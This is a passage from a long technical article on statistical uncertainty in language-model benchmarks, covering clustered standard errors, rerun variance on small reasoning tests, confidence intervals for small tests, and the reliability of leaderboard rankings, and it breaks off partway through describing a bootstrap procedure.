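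Reuel and colleagues recommend rerunning each model and comparing the variation between runs with the differences between models. If the runs vary little and the models differ a lot, they write, users can conclude that the differences are genuine. This is true for the questions in the benchmark, but reruns don't show how much the scores would change with a different sample of questions.

They also relay the advice that a benchmark should reliably detect an improvement of 1%. Miller calculated that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 1-point difference takes nine times as many, or about 8,700.

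### Papers that claim a record

Most papers on language models don't introduce a benchmark. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) examines this wider literature using 2,054 highly cited papers from 2020 to June 2024 that cite the reports on GPT-3 or GPT-4. The sample excludes books, opinion pieces and papers on other subjects. De Wynter used GPT-4o for nearly all the labeling.

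According to these labels, 57% of the papers claimed state-of-the-art results, meaning better results than any earlier system. In the May 2025 revision, de Wynter reports that about a quarter of these papers included statistical tests, a smaller share than among papers that made no such claim. Ideally the share would be larger, since a claim to have beaten every earlier system especially needs a test.

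Even a quarter may overstate how many of these papers tested their main result. The instructions to GPT-4o listed Pearson correlation as an example of a significance test, so a paper could be counted for reporting a correlation, for example between a metric and human ratings, without ever testing whether its new system was better than the old one.

De Wynter also labeled 100 papers by hand, and GPT-4o's label for statistical tests was correct on 89% of them, give or take 6.75 points. If it was also wrong on 11% of the papers claiming a record, and all the errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 14% or as high as 36%. De Wynter noticed that the model tended to miss passages that met the criteria, which could make the measured share too low, although the loose definition raises it.

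The share of record-claiming papers with significance tests fell between 2023 and 2024, but this is weak evidence of a real change. The corpus has 294 such papers from 2023 and 535 from 2024. With samples of this size and a share near 25%, a fall has to exceed about 6 percentage points to be statistically significant, before allowing for labeling errors. The 2024 papers also had less than six months to collect citations, so those in a highly cited corpus may be unusual. The figures for another trend over the same period are inconsistent, since the main text gives a 15% increase in claims that models can reason, while an appendix gives a fall from 35% of papers to 31%.

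Among the 1,059 most cited papers in this group, de Wynter found no significant difference in citations between papers with and without significance tests.

### What the missing analysis would contain

For a benchmark of unrelated right-or-wrong questions, the missing analysis is mostly the paired comparison from the worked example at the start, with a correction for multiple comparisons if there are many models. Chandrahas applied this kind of analysis to a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, five of the eight gaps between neighboring models in the ranking were significant. The analysis therefore supported most of the ranking and identified three places where the order could be luck.

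Many benchmarks need one more step, because their questions come in groups. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller adjusts for this with the clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions that share a passage. If scores on the same passage tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes.

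Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 passages. Each score has variance v, and the scores of two questions on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3.

1. The ordinary squared standard error is v/1,000, or 0.0010v.
2. Each passage has 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, so there are 9,000 pairs in total. Their products average 0.3v.
3. The added term is 9,000 × 0.3v / 1,000², or 0.0027v.
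4. The clustered squared standard error is 0.0037v, which is 3.7 times the ordinary one. The standard error is √3.7, or about 1.9, times as large.

For groups of m questions with a correlation of ρ, the standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the questions were independent. In this example, the 1,000 questions are only as informative as about 270 independent ones. If a model gets 70% right, treating the questions as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval of 67.2% to 72.8%. Accounting for the correlation raises the standard error to 2.8 points and widens the interval to 64.5% to 75.5%.

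An average of 70% means an average of seven correct answers per passage. Each passage contributes the square of the difference between its number of correct answers and seven, so a passage with ten correct answers contributes 9. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these 100 squares, divided by 1,000. The only extra data needed is a column that records which passage each question belongs to.

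A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some benchmarks. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. On real model outputs, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.1.

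Clustering also affects comparisons between models. Suppose model A gets 70% of the 1,000 questions right and model B gets 67%, with A alone right on 123 questions and B alone on 93. In a paired comparison, the effect of clustering depends on how strongly the differences between A's and B's scores are correlated within a passage. These differences will often be less correlated than the scores themselves, because a hard passage lowers both models' scores and the shared drop cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

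| Correlation of differences within a passage | Standard error of A minus B (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent questions) | 1.5 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | −2.5 to 8.5 |

An analyst who ignored the passages would report a barely significant win for A, and a small correlation is enough to make the win no longer statistically significant.

Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and clusters, putting each standard error in parentheses beside its score, and listing the differences between models separately. If the correlation of the differences is 0.1, the entry for this example would be "A 70.0 (2.8), B 67.0 (2.9), A minus B 3.0, 95% interval −1.0 to 7.0, 1,000 questions in 100 passages".

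Some recent benchmark papers already include much of this reporting. *XREPOTEST* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which models write unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. It reports 95% intervals for 14 models from a bootstrap with 10,000 draws, and compares pairs of models with McNemar's test. It warns that models next to each other in the ranking may be statistically indistinguishable, particularly where pass rates are below 10%, but concludes that the larger gaps between groups of models are robust. Its tasks come from code repositories, and if several come from the same one, redrawing tasks one at a time would make the intervals too narrow, for the same reason as with reading passages.

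### Whether validity matters more

A reader could accept all of this and still think that error bars distract from a worse problem. Most of the review by Bean and colleagues is about construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Nearly every paper it examined had a weakness in at least one area. About a fifth didn't define what they measured, and almost half of the definitions given were contested.

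Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The objection is right that error bars can't fix a benchmark like that, but validity and uncertainty are separate problems. To conclude that model A is better at reasoning because it scored higher on a set of questions, a researcher has to show that A would also score higher on other questions of the same kind, and that such questions measure reasoning. A confidence interval helps with the first and evidence of validity with the second, and neither makes up for a lack of the other. Even a perfectly valid test with 50 questions will often put two similar models in the wrong order.

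The GSM8K paper compared models on grade-school mathematics problems over multiple runs and reported standard deviations. Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark generally valid for measuring mathematics at that level. But when other researchers tested models on new questions of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data, which error bars on the original scores could not have revealed.

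But finding such a drop is itself a statistical problem. Suppose a model gets 80% on 1,000 old questions and 76% on 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24/200), or about 3.3 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −2.4 to 10.4 points, which is consistent with both a serious drop and none. The same problem affects other evidence of validity, such as comparisons with human performance or with scores on a related benchmark, so people who care mainly about validity need error bars too.

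If a benchmark's developers define the full range of tasks and draw questions from it at random, the benchmark is more likely to represent the ability they care about, and the confidence interval applies to a real population of questions. Only 17.1% of the 445 papers used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data.

The objection is most convincing as advice about priorities, since a team designing a benchmark should settle what it measures before worrying about the precise size of its standard errors. It is a much weaker reason to omit standard errors from a finished paper, because calculating them from existing scores takes a few lines of code, whereas gathering evidence of validity may take a new study. Authors also seem to neglect uncertainty more than validity. Of the same 445 papers, 53.4% presented some evidence that their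 benchmark was valid, over three times the share that reported uncertainty or a statistical test. The standard for validity was lenient, though, because an argument that the design better captured what users want could be enough.

### The counts side by side

| Survey | Years of papers | Papers included | What counted | Who coded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie and colleagues | 2010–2020 | 769 translation papers | Significance test on metric scores | The researchers | At most 65.0% in any year (2011), with a sharp fall from 2016 |
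| Dror and colleagues | 2017 | 213 experimental papers on language processing | Significance test | The researchers | 35% at the conference, 55% in the journal |
| van der Lee and colleagues | 2018 | 89 text generation papers, about 50 of them with human ratings | Statistical analysis of human ratings | The researchers | 33% |
| Bean and colleagues | 2018–2024 | 445 benchmark papers | Uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 29 experts | 16.0% |
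| de Wynter | 2020–2024 | About 1,170 papers claiming a record, out of 2,054 | Statistical test, including correlation | GPT-4o | About 25% |
| Garces Arias and colleagues | 2022 and 2024 | Text generation papers, number not given | Statistical inference | Not stated | 32.6%, then 28.0% |
| Reuel and colleagues | Scored in 2024 | 24 benchmarks | Repeated runs, significance or uncertainty | At least two researchers each | 42% |
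| Mei and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 284 long-form generation papers with human ratings | Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the ratings | Five people | 9% |

Much of the drop in the last column, from 35% or more in 2017 to under 10% by 2025, could come from different counting rules rather than a trend. Mei and colleagues counted papers that reported only a standard deviation but not those that reported only a p-value, and Dror and colleagues did the opposite.

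The surveys also cover different kinds of papers. Marie and colleagues would count a paper as reporting significance tests if it tested its BLEU scores but gave only averages for its human ratings, while Mei and colleagues would not. De Wynter's figure is for papers that claim a record, which had fewer tests than the rest of the corpus.

To measure a trend, researchers have to apply the same rules to papers from different years. Marie and colleagues, Garces Arias and colleagues, and de Wynter all did this, and all found that reporting fell. The evidence is strongest for translation papers after 2016, because the fall is large and the coding rules are public. The more recent falls could easily come from changes in which papers the surveys included, so it isn't clear whether reporting has continued to decline since 2020.

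Among papers published since 2017, no survey found a majority that met its criterion, except for the 33 journal papers that Dror and colleagues reviewed. Most of the criteria were easy to meet. Marie and colleagues required only one tested comparison, and Reuel and colleagues required only a repeated evaluation. The share of individual comparisons that come with a test or an interval is therefore almost certainly lower than the share of papers that met the criteria. Coding errors are unlikely to change these findings, since nearly two-thirds of the papers that claim a record would still lack a test under the most favorable reading of GPT-4o's error rate.

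## Reasoning scores from a single run on a small test

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and researchers often compare them on small tests of competition mathematics. AIME'24, from the 2024 AIME competition, has 30 problems, and AMC'23, a common set from another competition, has 40. One more correct answer on AIME'24 raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

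### Where the variance comes from

Language models generate words partly at random. A reasoning model may generate thousands of words for one problem, and a different word early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. We can describe this with a probability pᵢ that the model answers question i correctly.

Suppose an evaluator draws N questions at random from a large population, runs the model K times on each, and averages all the scores.

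1. One answer to question i scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of K independent answers has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K.
2. The mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the population of questions is the within-question variance.
3. Some questions are harder than others. The variance of pᵢ over the population is the between-question variance.
4. For one randomly drawn question, the K-run average therefore varies by the between-question variance plus the within-question variance divided by K. Averaging over N independent questions divides this by N:

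variance of the score = (between-question variance + within-question variance / K) / N

If a model always solves ten questions on a 30-question test, never solves another ten, and solves the remaining ten half the time, its expected score is 50%. The between-question variance is (10 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5²)/30, or 0.167, and the within-question variance is (10 × 0.25)/30, or 0.083. With one run, the standard error is √((0.167 + 0.083)/30), or 9.1 percentage points.

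| Runs | Standard error for new questions (points) | Standard error for the same 30 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Endless | 7.5 | 0 |

The last column leaves out the between-question variance, so it shows only how much the score would change if someone reran the same test. More runs cannot bring the middle column below 7.5, but more questions can. Answering 120 questions of the same mix once gives a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 for answering 30 questions four times.

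With one run, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. This is the usual variance formula for right-or-wrong scores, so an evaluator with only one run can still calculate a standard error that includes both kinds of variation.

Evaluators who rerun a test can easily get the error bar wrong. Ten runs on 30 questions produce 300 answers, and treating them as 300 independent questions gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The correct figure is 7.6 for new questions and 1.7 for the same 30. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this mistake in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. Intervals that pooled all the runs were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same 99. Another common choice is to report only the run-to-run variation. Wang criticizes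 the developers of Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on it.

### Gains that disappeared in reruns

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran a group of recently published reasoning models, most with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The original evaluations had used different software, temperatures and numbers of runs. The paper lists the number of answers per AIME'24 problem for 20 models. Three had only one and eight had five or fewer, while others had up to 64. The researchers reran every model with the same software and type of hardware, using ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones.

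Many of the models were made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) introduced one group of these, Open-RS, and reported that $42 of training had raised the score on AIME'24 from 28.8% to 46.7%, above OpenAI's o1-preview. The table compares the scores the paper published, without error bars, for its own model and three others with the averages from the reruns.

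| Model | AIME'24, as published by Dang and Ngo | AIME'24, ten runs (± standard deviation) | Gain over the base model in reruns, 95% interval | Gain on AIME'25 in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.8 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 1.0 (−3.4 to 5.4) | 2.4 |
| STILL-3 | 32.5 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 (1.1 to 10.9) | 1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 (2.8 to 13.8) | 8.0 |

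The intervals were calculated from the published means and standard deviations and cover only run-to-run variation on the same 30 problems. In the reruns, Open-RS3's gain fell from the claimed 17.9 points to 1.0, and DeepScaleR's fell from 14.3 to 8.3. STILL-3 did slightly better than originally reported, but it gained little on AIME'25 and only 1.0 point on AMC'23. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that among the models trained from this base, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks.

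The original Open-RS scores appear to come from single runs. On AIME'24 and AMC'23, all six scores for the three Open-RS models correspond to whole numbers of problems (for example, 46.7% is 14 out of 30). Averaging over many runs would rarely produce six such scores. However, Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 answers per problem for these models.

But a lucky run can't fully explain the score of 46.7%, which is 3.7 standard deviations above Open-RS3's average in the reruns. Something in the evaluation setup probably differed too. The other tests point to one such difference. Dang and Ngo took the base model's scores from earlier publications, and the base model did much better in the reruns. On AMC'23, Open-RS2's claimed gain of 17.1 points shrank to 1.5 in the reruns, because its own score fell from 80.0% to 73.0% and the base model's rose from 62.9% to 71.5%. On the larger test OlympiadBench,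 Open-RS1 scored about the same as before, and its claimed gain of 9.1 points shrank to 0.8 entirely because the base model rose from 43.3% to 52.4%. The base model's standard deviation between runs on that test was only 0.4 points, so repeating the run would not have exposed the problem. Dang and Ngo needed to run the baseline themselves, as did the translation researchers who copied BLEU scores.

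Some gains remained. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on written-out solutions from a stronger model, beat its starting model by 18.2 points on AIME'24 and 18.7 on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning also helped when it started from a model that had not yet been trained on such solutions. The Oat-Zero method raised one such model's score from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a 500-problem test.

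On AIME, however, that improvement did not carry over from one year's problems to the next. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points over the same model on AIME'24 but only 0.1 on AIME'25, and another method, LIMR, gained 10.0 points on the first and lost 0.9 on the second. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the methods had become tuned to familiar problems. That is plausible, but the choice of problems could also explain much of the difference. If a method's true gain varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average gain on 30 problems has a standard error of 5.5 points however many runs there are, and the difference between two years' gains has a standard error of 7.7 points. LIMR's drop of 10.9 points is then within the range of chance. Several methods did worse on AIME'25, but this adds less evidence than it seems to because they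 were all tested on the same 60 problems.

### How many runs are enough

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. They write that the standard deviation across runs ranged from 5 to 15 points, but 15 must be the difference between the best and worst runs. If a model answers the 30 questions on AIME'24 independently, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed 9.1 points, and it reaches that only if the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. In their reruns of the 1.5-billion-parameter base model and the nine models built on it, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was between 3.3 and 7.7 points.

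With a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.7. Comparing two models with ten runs each therefore has 80% power only if the true difference on those 30 problems is at least about 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same power takes about 63 runs per model, so ten runs are a minimum for detecting large effects, and small effects require more.

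Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the score of one 1.5-billion-parameter Open-RS model on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points between five computing clusters. By the same calculation, five ten-run averages would typically spread over 4 or 5 points even if hardware made no difference, so part of that variation is probably run noise. When they changed only the evaluation software, the model S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another, but with three runs each, this gap is not significant. Temperature had a larger effect, changing scores by up to 15 points.

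In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured how often the winner changes between single runs. They ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model, such as having it search through several partial solutions) 30 times each on six tasks. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model did so in 88%. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a 77% win rate means that the true gap is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. Similarly, DeepScaleR's lead over its base model on AIME'24 is probably real, but a comparison of one run with one run would fail to show it about 15% of the time.

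For three strategies on three tasks, Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores varied from run to run about as much at a temperature of 0 as at 0.7, and in some cases more. They suggest that the variation at 0 comes from the provider's infrastructure or from randomness in the strategies, but they did not test this. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average scores without making them more stable. For an arithmetic game, they could give search strategies a perfect evaluator of partial solutions, which raised the scores and reduced their variation.

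They divided the variance of individual scores into several sources and attributed only 1.2% (for strategies) and 0.6% (for models) to repeated runs. These shares could mislead because they cover only shifts that affect a whole run, such as every answer being slightly worse on one day. When a model solves question 7 on one run and question 12 on the next, that variation falls in the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the total. The within-question variance in the formula above consists mostly of these question-level changes, so it could be far larger than 1.2%.

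### When more runs help

The two studies that separated question variance from run variance seem to disagree about whether rerunning is worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues found that it achieved little. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The gain was small because models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left few problems where averaging could help. Wang, by contrast, recommends averaging over many runs to detect differences several times smaller.

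Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate one model's score from the difference between two models' scores. In a paired comparison, the between-question variance is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success. This variance can be close to zero if the same questions are hard for both.

Suppose a second model takes the 30-question test above. Both models always solve the same ten questions and never solve another ten, but the second model solves the remaining ten 60% of the time instead of 50%. Its true lead is 3.3 points. With one run per model, the standard error of the difference is 7.4 points, too large to detect the lead. Ten runs reduce it to 2.5 points, and 64 runs reduce it to 1.3, which is small enough to detect the lead, even though the standard error of each model's own score stays close to 7.5 points.

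Suppose instead that the second model always solves six questions that the first never solves, never solves five that the first always solves, and matches it on the rest. Its lead is still 3.3 points on average, but the standard error would be 11 points even after endless runs, because the result depends almost entirely on which questions the test contains. Rerunning is therefore most useful for comparing similar models, such as two versions of one model.

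In most of Wang's measurements, variation between runs added more to the standard error of a difference than variation between questions. On MATH500, the question component was usually less than half the run component. It was about a sixth of the run component for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on 500 software tasks. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models has to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs, and by about 8 points in a paired one. If the comparison is paired and scores are averaged over runs, 2 to 4 points are enough.

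Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 for most models and say that their figures apply only to their own benchmark and temperature. On another code test, Wang found that question noise was larger than run noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Rerunning should therefore help more at the higher temperatures common for reasoning models.

For a fixed budget, they also derive the best number of runs per question:

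best K = √( (within-question variance / between-question variance) × (cost of a question / cost of an answer) )

On their benchmark the ratio of the variances was about 0.28. If writing and checking a new problem costs as much as generating 100 answers, the best number of runs is √28, or about five. If it costs only as much as ten answers, the best number is one or two, and the rest of the budget is better spent on more problems. These figures apply to estimating one model's score. For comparing similar models, the formula would use the variances of the difference between their scores, and the best number of runs would be higher.

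An average over many runs may also not be the quantity of interest. Wang describes two models, one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and one that does so 90% of the time. If users can generate many answers and take a majority vote, both models approach 100% accuracy, and the large difference in their average scores no longer matters.

### Evidence that scores are stable

Repeated runs sometimes produce similar scores. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centered language models, the developers ran each model three times on each Arabic benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. A reader could conclude that single runs are usually fine.

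The variation was very uneven, though, and the tests with the most of it tended to be small. The formula predicts this. If we set the within-question variance to 0.09, which fits the 100-question test in the report, and assume the same value everywhere, we get the following standard deviations between runs:

| Test | Questions | Predicted (points) | Observed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, in the reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 30 | 5.5 | 3.3 to 7.7 |
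| AA-LCR-Ar, questions about long documents | 100 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| AraDiCE-Culture, questions about Arab culture | 180 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| ArabicMMLU, exam questions | about 14,000 | 0.25 | 0.2 or less |

Test size explains most of the difference between the alarming results on AIME and the reassuring ones in *Jais 3*. A single run is inadequate for a test with 30 questions, but it is adequate for one with thousands unless the models score within a fraction of a point of each other.

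A score can also be stable across reruns and still be imprecise. The 32-billion-parameter Jais model scored 87.5% on AraDiCE-Culture, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points between runs. But the test has only about 180 questions, so the standard error from sampling questions is about 2.5 points, nearly four times as large. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is itself very uncertain. If the estimate is 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.5 to 6.3 points.

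All these studies reran models that were already trained, so they don't measure the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which covers models that reason in Greek, found that for a 35-billion-parameter model this variation was larger than the effect of any change to the data or the training recipe. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 training runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. Few research groups could afford that. The reruns of Open-RS3 show that this particular model is hardly better than its base model on AIME'24, but one trained model is weak evidence for or against the method that produced it.

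### Confidence intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* explains why this approximation fails on small tests.

The main problem is that the standard error is calculated from the observed score. When chance moves a score toward 0% or 100%, the calculated standard error shrinks, so the interval is narrowest in some of the cases where it is least accurate. For example, a model whose true accuracy is 95% has a 21% chance of answering every question correctly on a 30-question test. If it does, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/30), or zero, and the interval is a single point at 100%, which excludes the true value.

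In simulations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap also did poorly. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, every resampled test has a perfect score, so the bootstrap interval has no width either.

The paper recommends two replacements for a single model's score on independent right-or-wrong questions. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo also recommends, asks which true accuracies are compatible with the observed score, and calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the score. For an observed accuracy p on n questions, with z = 1.96, it is

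[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The other is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and updates this with the results. After c correct and w wrong answers, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and w + 1, and the interval contains its middle 95%. On a 30-question test, the two methods agree to the nearest point in these examples:

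| Correct answers | Score | Usual 95% interval | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 47% | 29% to 65% | 30% to 64% |
| 29 | 97% | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

The choice of interval matters a great deal for a strong model on an easy test, where the usual interval may include scores above 100% or have zero width. It makes little difference for scores near the middle of the scale.

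To compare two models, the same approach draws many values from each model's Beta distribution and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Dang and Ngo reported that Open-RS3 solved 14 AIME'24 problems and Open-RS1 solved nine. These counts give an interval of roughly −8 to 39 points for the difference, with about a 90% probability that Open-RS3 is better. In the reruns, the two models' averages were 0.8 points apart. If the answers to each question are available, the paper recommends a paired Bayesian model, which gives a narrower interval when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions.

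When a score is averaged over several runs, the repeated answers to each question form a cluster, like several questions about one passage. Answers within a cluster are not independent, so neither the Wilson formula nor the simple Beta distribution applies directly. In the simulations with clustered data, even the clustered standard error was too small when the test was small. Only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate came close to 95% coverage at every test size. For ten runs on AIME'24, this model would treat the data as 30 clusters of ten answers.

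The Bayesian intervals depend on a starting assumption that some people will consider arbitrary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* simulated models that were mostly very good or very bad while still treating every accuracy as equally likely at the start, and the Bayesian intervals generally remained at least as accurate as the usual ones. Wang considers the usual method safe above about 100 questions, while the paper sets no cutoff because the answer depends on the data. For independent right-or-wrong scores, the Wilson interval makes a cutoff unnecessary, because it works on small tests and gives nearly the same result as the usual formula on large ones.

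## Public rankings and company announcements

A public leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a shared test, which implies that each model is better than the one directly below it. Neighboring models usually have nearly equal scores, so checking that one is better takes a far more precise test than telling the top of the list from the bottom. The model in first place also probably got there partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. A comparison of two models chosen in advance doesn't have this problem.

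### Neighbors on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) audited 394 claims on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Each claim was that one provider's model beat the model ranked just below it, which came from another provider. The leaderboard ranks models by the unweighted average of their accuracies on six benchmarks, which contain 28,659 questions in total.

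The basic test is the paired comparison from the worked example at the start, adapted to an average of six accuracies. For each benchmark b, it takes the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question and divides it by the number of questions n_b. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is then

SE = √( (1/36) × Σ variance_b / n_b )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z. Yang and Chen count a claim as supported if z is above about 1.64, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

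Only 3 of the 394 claims passed, those of the three top-ranked models. The median z was 0.17, so the typical gap was about a sixth of its standard error, and 95% of the claims had a z below about 0.8.

This result was almost inevitable. With 395 models on a 100-point scale, neighboring models can be at most about 0.25 points apart on average. Benchmarks of this size would give a paired standard error of roughly half a point, so a gap has to be about 0.8 points to pass the significance test. The scale would need more than 300 points for every pair of neighbors to have a gap that large.

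If someone paired equally good models at random and named one of each pair the winner in advance, about 20 of 394 such claims would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Fewer passed here because a ranking puts the models with the most similar scores next to each other, which makes the gaps between them smaller.

Every model in the audit is also more than two years old and well behind current ones, because Yang and Chen took the question-level results from a 2024 paper on shortening benchmarks. On the leaderboard's second version, 5 of the top 30 claims passed the same uncorrected test. The share of unresolved neighbors depends mostly on how crowded the ranking is and how many questions the benchmarks have, so the figure of 391 in 394 shouldn't be applied to a list of ten models.

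### Unresolved neighbors and clear distances

A claim that fails a significance test may still be true. With a gap of 0.085 points and a standard error of 0.5, z is 0.17 and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to 1.1 points, so the higher-ranked model could be a full point better or almost a point worse.

Treating two models as equal whenever the difference between them is unresolved also leads to an absurd conclusion. The fourth-place model would be as good as the fifth, the fifth as good as the sixth, and so on, until a model near the top was as good as one near the bottom.

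To argue that two models are equal for practical purposes, an evaluator has to choose a difference too small to matter and show that the whole interval lies within it. If half a point is the largest difference that users would ignore, the interval above is too wide to show either that the models are equal or that one is better.

Small gaps between neighbors still add up across a ranking. If every pair of neighbors were 0.085 points apart and the standard error stayed at 0.5, two models ten places apart would differ by 0.85 points, just enough to pass the significance test. Models a hundred places apart would differ by 8.5 points, or 17 standard errors. A ranking can therefore be quite reliable for separating the top quarter from the bottom quarter even if it is almost useless for choosing between neighbors.

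*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) reports the same pattern in a much smaller ranking. Sarkar asked eight open models to describe the structure of the same prompts several times and ranked them by how consistent their answers were, then repeatedly resampled the prompts with replacement and re-ranked the models on each sample. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the new rankings, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. Each of the middle four kept its place in only 27% to 48%.

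The top two models each held their place 68% of the time, so the table shows which model was worst but not which was best. The first-place model had usable results on only three prompts, compared with 22 for the second-place model.

### Why the top score is too high

Suppose two models would each get 70% right on average over all possible tests. On any one test, each scores either 69% or 71%, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each score is unbiased because it averages 70%. But the higher score is 71% unless both models score 69%, which happens a quarter of the time, so the higher score averages 70.5%.

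The top score in a ranking is too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. Each model's score is unbiased before the ranking, but picking the highest one favors a lucky draw of questions as well as ability.

The effect grows with the number of close competitors and with the noise in each score. Among ten equally good models with independent errors, the top score is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. On a 500-task test where all ten have a true accuracy of 75%, that is 3.0 points. In practice the inflation is smaller, because a test with unusually easy tasks raises every model's score. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.6, the inflation is about 1.9 points.

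An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct the inflation in the top model's score, because it is centered on that score. If ten models are equally good and their errors are independent, the usual 95% interval around the top score contains that model's true accuracy only about 78% of the time.

Inflation also affects high-ranking models below first place. Among models of equal ability, scores are too high on average for those that rank high and too low for those that rank low.

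### Re-ranking the models on redrawn tasks

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation and subtracts it. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks from 12 code repositories. The paper uses a snapshot of the benchmark's leaderboard from February 27, 2026, with 173 entries. Most entries combine a language model with software that lets it edit and run code. Two entries, both built on Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first place at 79.2%.

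The method is a variant of the bootstrap:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement.
2. Score all 173 entries on the drawn tasks and rank them again.
3. Take the entry that now ranks first, and subtract its score on the original 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
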